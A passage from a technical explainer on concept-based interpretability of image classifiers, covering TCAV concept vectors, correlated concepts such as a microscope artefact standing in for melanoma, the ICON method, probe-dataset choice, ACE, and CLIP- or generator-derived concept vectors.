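More examples improved the ordinary vectors but did little for the pattern-based ones. If 99 of 100 horse pictures show grass, one picture of a horse on a beach barely changes the average behind a pattern-based vector, but a classifier can shift its boundary to fit that picture. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore recommend pattern-based vectors when examples are scarce and classifier-based vectors when examples are plentiful.

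An accompanying feature can also produce a high TCAV score by itself. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained networks on different versions of a generated set of pictures of coloured and textured shapes. When every combination of colour and shape was equally common, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. They were slightly similar when only triangles could be red, and nearly identical when red and triangles always occurred together.

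In the version where only triangles could be red, "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour was not part of the definition. The network missed none of the 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, so the researchers think it probably didn't use red. This result shows that the network didn't need red, but red may still have raised the logit, because anything red had to be a triangle and red was therefore good evidence for the class.

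Concepts that exclude each other have the opposite effect. Each shape has a single colour, and the vector for "red" pointed partly away from the vectors for "blue" and "green". A positive sensitivity to "red" can therefore partly reflect the absence of blue.

The level of correlation between concepts at which a linear classifier gets worse probably depends on the setting. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, studied the effect of correlation in two language models, using generated sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject area. Linear classifiers identified these concepts about equally well until the correlation between two concepts in the training sentences passed 0.5, and then got worse.

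They also used sparse autoencoders, which learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of features, few of them active at once. Most features responded to only one concept, but changing a feature to steer the model often changed several concepts in the output together. Concept sensitivity measures the effect of a very small step of the same kind, so a vector that detects only one concept may still affect others. Nobody has shown that image classifiers behave in the same way.

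### A microscope the network never saw

Concept sensitivity is meant to show whether a network uses a concept or only encodes it. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, tested this with pictures of skin lesions. They removed every picture that showed the edge of a microscope lens, trained a VGG-16 on the rest, and inserted an artificial lens into 10% to 90% of the melanoma pictures in the test set.

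The network's training images did not include the microscope artefact, so the researchers took its true importance in the last two layers to be zero. To compare methods, they calculated each concept's share of a method's total score across nine diagnoses and nine artefacts. The microscope's share was less than 1% in every test set with ICON, their own method, but up to 12% when concepts were scored by how accurately a linear classifier detected them, corrected for chance. Its TCAV scores stayed high with both ordinary and pattern-based vectors.

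The test sets themselves offer a likely explanation. Every picture with the microscope was a melanoma. If the network's late layers ignore the microscope, the average activations of those pictures are simply the melanoma average, $\mu_M$. Let $\mu_O$ be the average for the other lesions and $q$ the share of melanomas among the pictures without the microscope. The pattern-based vector is then

$$\mu_M - \big[q\,\mu_M + (1-q)\,\mu_O\big] = (1-q)(\mu_M - \mu_O).$$

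When scaled to length 1, this vector equals the melanoma vector for any value of $q$. A user who labels it "microscope" will find that the microscope raises the melanoma logit. This would also explain why the scores were already high when only 10% of the melanomas had the artefact. The TCAV score worsens the problem by ignoring how small each sensitivity is.

The test put concept vectors at a disadvantage that a careful user could partly avoid. Adding the microscope to benign lesions too would have given both groups the same mix of diagnoses and removed melanoma from the vector. This is easy with an artificial lens but often impossible with real artefacts, because their correlations are already present in the collection. The test also assumed that the true importance is zero, which is questionable because an unfamiliar object can change a network's output even if the network never learned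 to rely on it.

In a second test, Rane and colleagues used a network that had learned to rely somewhat on the microscope. They added a timestamp, which no network had trained on, only to pictures that already had the microscope. The timestamp received about 9% with the pattern-based vector and between 0.5% and 11% with the ordinary one, depending on the test set, while ICON again gave it less than 1%. Better estimates of the direction therefore don't solve the problem of correlated concepts.

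### How ICON divides the variance

ICON (Independent Canonical Concepts) analyses all the concepts and the outcome the network predicts together. It measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the others.

The method looks for a weighted sum of the concepts and a weighted sum of the activations that vary together as strongly as possible, a technique called partial least squares. It subtracts both from the data, looks for the next pair, and stops when a new pair adds less than 1%. Within each pair, it then brings in the concepts one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest weight. Each concept gets credit only for variation that the earlier ones left unexplained. The share of concept $k$ in the layer is

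$$\text{share}_k = \frac{\sum_i \lVert \gamma_i \rVert^2\, \Delta_{i,k}}{\text{total variance of the layer}},$$

where $\Delta_{i,k}$ is the extra variance that the concept explains in the $i$-th activation sum, and $\gamma_i$ holds the weights that rebuild the layer from that sum. The shares of the concepts, the outcome and an unexplained remainder add up to 1.

Suppose a layer has a single activation, with half its variance due to melanoma and half to noise, and the microscope has a correlation of 0.9 with melanoma. Alone, the microscope explains 0.9² × 50% = 40.5% of the variance. ICON adds melanoma first, which explains 50%. The microscope then explains no additional variance, so its share is zero.

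The same rule can hide a concept that the network does use. If the activation is the sum of both variables, each on the same scale, they matter equally, but the rule assigns 95% of the variance to whichever comes first and 5% to the other. Rane and colleagues chose this rule to reduce false alarms, and note that there is no uniquely correct way to divide shared variance.

The researchers tested ICON on simulated images for which they knew the correct answers. Of 100 candidate concepts, 15 affected the image, and most of the other 85 were either irrelevant or merely correlated with one of the 15. They measured error across 90 networks on a scale from 0 to 1. At two inner layers, ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22, while the best of seven other methods had 0.52 and 0.39. At the logit, a standard regression measure was slightly better, at 0.14 against ICON's 0.15. The correct answers in this test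 were shares of variance, which is what ICON estimates, so some of the concept vectors' error only reflects their different scale, as the researchers acknowledge.

Concepts with no effect allow a fairer comparison of the methods. When the correlation between such a concept and one that had an effect rose from 0 to 0.6, its score from a linear classifier grew 8 to 12 times, while its score from ICON grew by at most 20%.

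ICON also has to detect shortcuts that are present. The researchers trained ten skin-lesion networks with the microscope in 0% to 90% of the melanoma pictures. The microscope's share at the logits, excluding the unexplained part, rose from about 0% to 43%. The network trained without the microscope and one trained with it in 40% of melanomas both encoded it in their early layers. Later layers filtered it out in the first network but kept it in the second. Following a concept through the layers can therefore indicate whether a network uses it or only encodes it.

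However, the nine artefacts and nine diagnoses left about 80% or more of the variance unexplained at every hidden layer. This variance may come from missing concepts or from concepts that the layer stores in a non-linear form, and ICON can't distinguish between the two.

The researchers did not know which concepts the brain-scan network used, so they looked for independent evidence. The network identified binge drinkers with 60% accuracy. ICON attributed its output mainly to sex, while the linear classifiers also pointed to body mass index and other health measures. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This supports ICON's result, although drinking could still explain the remaining accuracy above chance.

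ICON doesn't replace concept sensitivity, because it doesn't measure what would happen if the concept changed. Suppose a tag adds 5 to a logit but appears in only 1% of pictures, and everything else gives the logit a standard deviation of 2. The tag contributes a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 25 ≈ 0.25, compared with 4 from everything else, so its share of the total variance is only about 6%. A sensitivity test with a good vector would find the large effect. A high share is also still a correlation, and Rane and colleagues recommend following it up with a targeted test.

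### Layers and positions that disagree

Even a well-chosen vector represents a concept at only one layer. Nicolson and colleagues asked whether a step along the vector at one layer could have the same effect, for every picture, as a step along some vector at a later layer. They proved that this is possible only if the part of the network between the two layers is linear, apart from a component that repeats exactly with each step. Trained networks are very unlikely to have this form, and in a ResNet-50 the researchers could not find a matching vector even by searching for one directly.

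Tests at different layers can therefore disagree. In the generated pictures, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at another, although linear classifiers recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer. In the ResNet-50, stripes appeared to raise the logits for "tiger" and "leopard" near the end of the network but had no clear effect earlier.

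To measure how often this happens, they let $s$ be the share of layers at which a concept scores above the average for random vectors, and computed

$$\text{consistency} = |2s - 1|.$$

The result is 0.8 if nine of ten layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.84 for the generated pictures and 0.87 for a selection of concepts and classes in ImageNet. Most layers agreed on average, but 23% of the results for the generated pictures and 14% of those for ImageNet were 0.5 or lower. Testing one layer could therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from testing another.

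Position matters too. In a convolutional layer, the concept vector has a separate entry for each channel at each position in the grid. Nicolson and colleagues measure how much a position $(h, w)$ counts by the length of the vector there:

$$\text{spatial norm}(h, w) = \sqrt{\sum_c v_{h,w,c}^2}$$

When the example pictures had stripes only on the left, the vector was close to zero on the right. The researchers used such vectors to test whether the network was sensitive to where the stripes were, which a general vector for stripes would not have shown. For a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", the concept "stripes on the left" had a high TCAV score, while "stripes on the right" often had no significant effect.

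### Checking the vector before trusting the score

Nicolson and colleagues applied their checks to a network that detects melanoma and found that sensible-looking scores could come from unusable vectors. Irregular or atypical lesion features raised the melanoma score at many layers, as a dermatologist would expect. But with random comparison images, the vectors for the medical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate on new examples. With comparison images that lacked the feature, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%, but the vectors for "regular" and "irregular" blood vessels were then more similar to each other than most other pairs were. Vectors for opposite concepts should not point the same way, so the researchers rejected both sets.

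Low accuracy on new pictures is a good reason to reject a vector, but a vector with high accuracy can still be wrong. Comparing the vectors of related concepts takes little computation and can reveal a mix-up between them. Tabulating how often the concept occurs with each class and with other labelled concepts also helps, because a vector made from examples that are all melanomas will partly represent melanoma.

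To map what the vector responds to in a particular picture, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues multiply each activation by the matching entry in the vector and add up the products at each position. The maps showed that the vector for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the picture, possibly to detect the sky. Using the same weights at every position reduced this reliance. For the melanoma network, the spatial norms showed that the vector for dark borders mainly covered the top edge. Randomly flipping the example pictures barely changed the norms but improved the vector's accuracy.

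Users can also test a vector on classes for which they know the answer. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested "dog" on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found scores of about 0.7 for dog breeds and close to 0.5 for most others. At several late layers, the dog breeds did not stand out. The researchers attribute this to poor vectors rather than poor separation, so a user who picks the layer with the highest accuracy may pick a layer with a poor vector. Users can also test a network trained without the concept, like the one trained without microscope images. A high score there suggests a problem with the vector or the examples.

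If the ordinary and pattern-based vectors give different scores, unrelated variation or differences in scale may have tilted the ordinary one. Even if the scores agree, both vectors may contain the same accompanying feature. The most direct safeguard is to change the concept in real pictures and measure the logit, which requires no vector. This is possible for the brightness of an X-ray but not for the sex of the person in a brain scan, where the nearest substitute was to retrain the network on balanced data.

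## One scene classifier, two image collections: the cost of choosing examples

A heatmap needs only a network and a picture. A concept test lets the user choose the concepts, but it also needs pictures of each one. The user has to think of concepts worth testing, find or label examples, pick comparison images, and remove features that the examples share by accident, such as the pasture around horses. Much of this work must be repeated in each new field, because photographs of striped shirts don't help with studying retinas. Adebayo and colleagues needed a radiologist to label their X-rays.

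Ready-made examples often come from Broden, a collection of 63,305 pictures with labels for 1,197 concepts. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, an average concept there has about 50 examples, and one picture may show several concepts. In *LG-CAV*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) kept only the pictures with a single labelled concept, which left 17,746 pictures and 468 concepts. They also found that ordinary concept vectors built from just 10 concept examples and 10 comparison images sorted new pictures correctly 65% to 73% of the time, depending on the network, compared with 50% for guessing.

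Comparison images are easier to collect than concept examples, because a user can draw them at random from any large unlabelled collection, but they can't make up for a shortage of concept examples. If the concept vector is a difference of averages and both groups vary equally, its variance is proportional to $1/n + 1/N$, for $n$ concept examples and $N$ comparison images. With 50 of each, this sum is 0.04. Raising $N$ to 500 lowers it to 0.022, and no number of comparison images brings it below 0.02.

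A few striped pictures among the comparison images do little harm to such a vector. If a tenth of them have the same kind of stripes as the examples, the difference between the averages is a tenth shorter but points the same way. A systematic difference between the two groups, such as a different camera, does more damage because it changes the direction.

### Two vectors for the same concept

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much the choice of probe dataset matters. A probe dataset is the collection of labelled pictures that supplies the concepts, and it is usually not the training data. They explained the same network, a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 to recognise 365 kinds of scene, once using ADE20k (19,733 images) and once using Pascal (10,103 images). Both datasets are parts of Broden and have labels for objects and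 their parts.

For TCAV, they chose 32 fairly common concepts, such as "ceiling", "person" and "water", and fitted a vector for each concept in each collection at the last layer before the logits. They checked each vector with the AUC, the probability that a random picture with the concept ranks above a random picture without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The vectors averaged 92.0% for ADE20k and 88.1% for Pascal, so most of them would pass the usual check.

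Yet the two vectors for the same concept pointed in almost unrelated directions. Their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, is 0 when they are perpendicular. It averaged 0.087, an angle of about 85 degrees. The paper's text gives the average as 0.078, but that is the median of the 32 values in its appendix, and their mean is 0.087. The highest similarity was 0.267, for "ceiling", and the similarity for "rock" was −0.024. Random directions in a layer of 512 activations, the size of this one, have cosines with a standard deviation of about 0.044, so the typical pair was only slightly more similar than expected by chance.

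Two nearly perpendicular vectors can both detect a concept if it looks different in the two collections. Pascal's bedrooms tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Suppose a bed raises the first of two activations in one collection and the second in the other. The vectors are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each perfectly separates pictures with beds from pictures without them in its own collection. If the gradient of a class's logit is (2, −1), the sensitivity to "bed" is 2 with the first vector and −1 with the second. At this layer the gradient is the same for every picture, so the TCAV score would be 1 with the first collection and 0 with the second.

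Ramaswamy and colleagues compared vectors rather than TCAV scores, so they didn't measure how often a conclusion would flip like this. Their comparison also lacks a baseline, such as the cosine between vectors from two halves of ADE20k. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that fitted vectors can differ considerably even when only the random comparison images change. But a vector fitted to nearly 12,000 ADE20k pictures should vary less than one fitted to a few dozen, so random sampling variation is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

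The other methods tested in the paper also gave conflicting results. One baseline, simpler than TCAV, ignores the network's activations and predicts the network's answers from the concept labels alone. It explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but by plaything and road with Pascal. Such a method can choose only among the labels in the collection, and if the collection contains few hockey arenas, a handful of pictures can decide the result.

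They also used NetDissect, which names single units of the network after the concepts they respond to. In the appendix, 69 of 123 units got very different names with the two collections (60 in the main text). One unit was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 responded strongly to both of their named concepts, so units that respond to two concepts explain few of the disagreements.

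### Bathrooms and toilets

Even with a good collection, the labelled concepts may not be ones the network relies on. Ramaswamy and colleagues reason that if a network recognises bathrooms by their toilets, toilets should be easier for it to recognise than bathrooms. They tested this with average precision. To calculate it, a classifier ranks all the pictures. For each picture that really shows the concept, one takes the pictures ranked at least that high and finds the share that show the concept. Average precision is the mean of these shares. They adjusted it as if every concept and every scene appeared in one picture out of 365, so that rare and common ones were comparable.

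The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. On a collection of bird photographs, with a similar adjustment, it was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. The researchers then examined explanations of ten random scenes, produced by a method that splits each prediction into contributions from concepts. In all ten cases, at least one top concept was harder to learn than the scene. "Bathroom", for example, scored 43.3%, while its five most important concepts scored from 39.9% for "toilet" down to 9.6% for "screen door".

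They recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This is stricter than the evidence requires, because a network can combine several unreliable cues into a reliable answer. If five independent cues are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time. The comparison also favoured the scenes, because the scene network had trained on them directly, while the concept classifiers were linear fits to the activations of a network trained on ImageNet, some fitted on little more than ten examples. Still, a direction that detects screen doors badly probably doesn't represent them.

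### How many concepts people can use

Longer lists of concepts also make more work for people reading the explanations. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them among four kinds of explanation. People in the three concept groups ticked the concepts they saw in a photograph, and a web page added up the scores for four scenes. They then guessed which scene the network had chosen. The fourth group saw ten example pictures for each scene instead. The researchers used only photographs where correct ticks would lead to the network's answer, so perfect ticking would have given 100% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing.

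| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Network's answer predicted | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example pictures | not applicable | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

People overlooked more concepts as the list grew. The prediction figures for the concept groups were calculated from the scores that people's ticks produced. The best concept group was only 4.8 points above the group that saw example pictures, which took less time. With 25 people in each of these two groups and standard deviations of 23.9 and 30.2 points, chance could easily produce a gap that size.

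The researchers conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. The evidence for that limit comes more from people's preferences than from their performance. When people chose among 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32, and 6% preferred 64. But their predictions were about as accurate with 32 concepts as with 8, and nobody did the task with 64. The limit may also be higher for TCAV, because it gives one score per concept for a whole class and readers don't have to tick any concepts themselves.

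At the same speed of 46.2 seconds per picture for 32 concepts, one person would need roughly 128 hours to label 10,000 pictures, which would cost about $1,540 at the study's rate of $12 an hour. The labels would also miss more than two fifths of the concepts present, so a usable collection would need trained labellers or several people per picture.

### Staying close to the training pictures

Pascal was arguably a poor choice for explaining a scene network. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset whose pictures resemble the training data, and they describe a way to check the match. The user keeps the network's activations, discards its last layer, and fits a new one on the probe dataset to reproduce the network's original answers. The new layer agreed with the original 63.7% of the time on Pascal and 75.7% on ADE20k. For a bird classifier and test pictures from its own collection,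 agreement was 89.3%. The researchers treat these figures as upper bounds for explanations that use only labelled concepts, because such explanations have less information than the full activations.

ADE20k is therefore the better match, and it also gives the more sensible explanation of the hockey arena. Two collections and one scene network are too few to show how much an even closer match would help, but the advice is reasonable.

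Concept examples should look like the training pictures, which removes part of the freedom that made concept tests attractive. The user can still choose a concept that nobody labelled during training, but a close-up of striped fabric, though easy to find, may be a poor guide to how a wildlife classifier represents stripes. If a concept never occurs in the training data, no closely matching collection exists. The nearest substitute is to add the concept to ordinary training pictures, which is easy for a hospital tag but hard for a new kind of lesion.

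A probe dataset that closely matches the training data also carries over its correlations, the problem that made "microscope" look like "melanoma". The user may have to break those correlations, for example by adding images of horses without pasture, even though this makes the probe dataset less like the training data.

### Concepts cut from the class's own pictures

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which finds concepts automatically so the user doesn't have to name them in advance. Adebayo and colleagues later tried it on hidden shortcuts. ACE starts with about 50 pictures of one class and cuts each of them up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. It resizes each of the resulting segments, about 7,250 in total, runs them through the network, and groups those with similar activations.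 After discarding segments that fit their group badly, it uses each group as the examples for a concept and computes that concept's TCAV score.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes in Inception V3. They showed 30 people sets of six pictures and asked which one didn't belong. People were right 99% of the time for ACE's groups and 97% for concepts humans had labelled. For the "basketball" class, the players' jerseys mattered more to the network than the ball, and jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training pictures the researchers inspected. When they removed the five most important concepts from test pictures, the network misclassified more than 80% of those it had previously got right.

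With ACE, users have to interpret groups instead of collecting examples. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) points out that the groups come without labels, so somebody has to inspect them. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked people to describe a group in one word, an average of 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". A user who thinks the group represents faces will draw a different conclusion from its score than one who thinks it represents people. ACE also finds only concepts that appear in the class's own pictures, so it can't test concepts from outside the data.

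Later methods look for concept directions in other ways. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR conference on computer vision, tested whether the concepts from seven of them account for a network's output. ACE was not among the seven. For each class $i$, they add up the concepts that a method reports,

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\,c_{i,k}(x),$$

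where $c_{i,k}(x)$ measures how strongly concept $k$ is present in picture $x$ and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is the importance that the method assigns to it. If the explanation is faithful, these sums should be close to the network's real logits. One of their two error measures turns both sets of logits into probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the explanation gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the error is 0.2.

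To check the measure, they used the network's own final weights as the explanation, and the error was zero. Random importances raised the error to 0.862, while an older measure still gave them a perfect score. They then had each method find five concepts per class in a ResNet-50 that recognises objects. Sparse autoencoders had the lowest error, 0.195, and the other methods ranged from 0.384 to 0.932. The method with an error of 0.384 picked the same top class as the network 99.7% of the time, so testing only the top class would have made it look almost perfect. For several methods, finding more concepts helped little or increased the error.

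This test is demanding because five concepts per class must reproduce the logits of every class by addition. A method can fail it and still identify a concept that matters. The test covers only the last layer, and it doesn't apply to TCAV scores, which measure sensitivity and aren't meant to add up to a logit. Still, it gives users good reason not to treat an automatically discovered list of concepts as a full account of a prediction, even if the pictures look convincing.

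### Concept vectors from a description

A user who can describe a concept may not need pictures of it. The methods for this rely on CLIP, a pair of networks for pictures and text that OpenAI trained to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, fit a linear map that turns a classifier's activations $z$ into an estimate of CLIP's numbers for the same picture, $W^\top z + b$. The fit uses ImageNet pictures and no concept labels. To get a text vector $t$, they average CLIP's output for several phrases, such as "a photo of red food". Apart from a scaling step, a picture matches the description to the degree

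$$t \cdot (W^\top z + b) = (Wt) \cdot z + t \cdot b.$$

The right-hand side shows that $Wt$ is a direction in the classifier's own layer, so a user could multiply it by the gradient as in an ordinary concept test. Moayeri and colleagues used the matches for other purposes, such as finding pictures and building concept bottleneck models. After fitting the map once, they could add any number of concepts without further training.

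They checked the matches on a collection with labels for 28 attributes and got an AUC of 0.8, with at least 0.75 for 72% of the attributes. Most networks did far better than chance on colours, textures and shapes, but only slightly better than chance on digits. The researchers suggest that training on ImageNet hardly requires networks to tell digits apart. We therefore can't tell from the score alone whether a weak match means that the network lacks the concept or that the text vector is poor.

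Like a linear classifier's weights, $Wt$ may detect a concept well and still point in the wrong direction. It also depends on CLIP's associations, which are harder for the user to inspect than a folder of photographs. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), which uses maps between vision networks and CLIP in both directions, notes that CLIP's vectors for text and pictures lie in separate regions. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to guess which concepts are worth testing.

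Huang and colleagues use CLIP as a teacher instead. CLIP scores how well each of 1,000 pictures matches the description, and training adjusts a vector $v$ in the classifier's layer to minimise

$$\frac{1}{1000}\sum_x \big(\cos(v, f(x)) - s(x)\big)^2,$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's activations for picture $x$ and $s(x)$ is CLIP's score. Adding the raw scores made the vectors worse. In ResNet-18, accuracy on new pictures was 67.2%, against 68.9% for ordinary vectors, because the two networks' scores have different ranges. Rescaling CLIP's scores to the classifier's average and spread raised accuracy to 74.9%, and two further refinements raised it to 77.5%.

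These vectors were also trained on 10 real examples of each concept, and one of the refinements depends on those examples. The figures therefore show that text can strengthen a small collection, but not that it can replace one. Huang and colleagues also report that their vectors line up better with the gradients of related classes, but they used a language model to judge from the names which concepts and classes are related. A vector scores well on this measure when it matches what the names suggest. If a network recognised zebras by the grass around them, an accurate vector for "striped" would score badly.

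### Generated examples

Image generators offer another way to turn a description into a concept vector. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) tested three generators on 41 concepts, using each to produce 200 pictures per concept. Generating the pictures for one concept took 5 to 10 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. The pictures from the one paid service cost about $150 in all, including edited photographs for a later test.

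Astolfi and colleagues compared generated pictures with real ones in four image classifiers. The average cosine between the two concept vectors was between 0.54 and 0.59, depending on the generator. With one generator, the cosine was 0.815 for "guitarist" and only 0.164 for "cast iron". These averages are much higher than the 0.087 between ADE20k and Pascal, but the two results aren't comparable because Astolfi and colleagues subtracted the same comparison average from both the real and generated averages, which raises the cosine. If all three averages were equally far apart, the angle between the vectors would be 60 degrees and their cosine 0.5. So if the two vectors have similar lengths, a cosine of 0.54 means that the generated average is almost as far from the real average as the comparison average is.

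The generated pictures were also less varied. Vectors from separate batches of them agreed more closely than vectors from separate batches of real pictures, so close agreement, usually a sign of a stable vector, would have been misleading here. Importance scores also differed between real and generated examples, by about 0.04 on average. The researchers then used a generator to edit the concept out of photographs, for example by removing the grass around a golf ball. The average score fell by 0.031 with vectors from real examples, but only by 0.013 to 0.016 with vectors from generated ones.

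One possible cause is that a network reacts differently to generated pictures in general. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) compared Inception V3's responses to 793 real photographs and their generated counterparts. The real photograph activated more of the relevant units in 60% of the pairs in one comparison and 68% in another. If the concept examples come from a generator and the comparison images from a camera, the vector may point partly towards generated images in general.

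Better generation reduces some of these problems but adds work. Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2024), in *Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning*, found that a standard generator didn't produce meaningful concepts, so they used reinforcement learning to adapt one to the task. De Santis and colleagues generated 200 pictures for each of six concepts and still had to go through them by hand to remove errors. For all 41 concepts in the larger study, that would mean looking at 8,200 pictures per generator. Making the comparison images with the same generator would be an easy precaution, because whatever its pictures have in common should largely cancel out, but this still needs testing.
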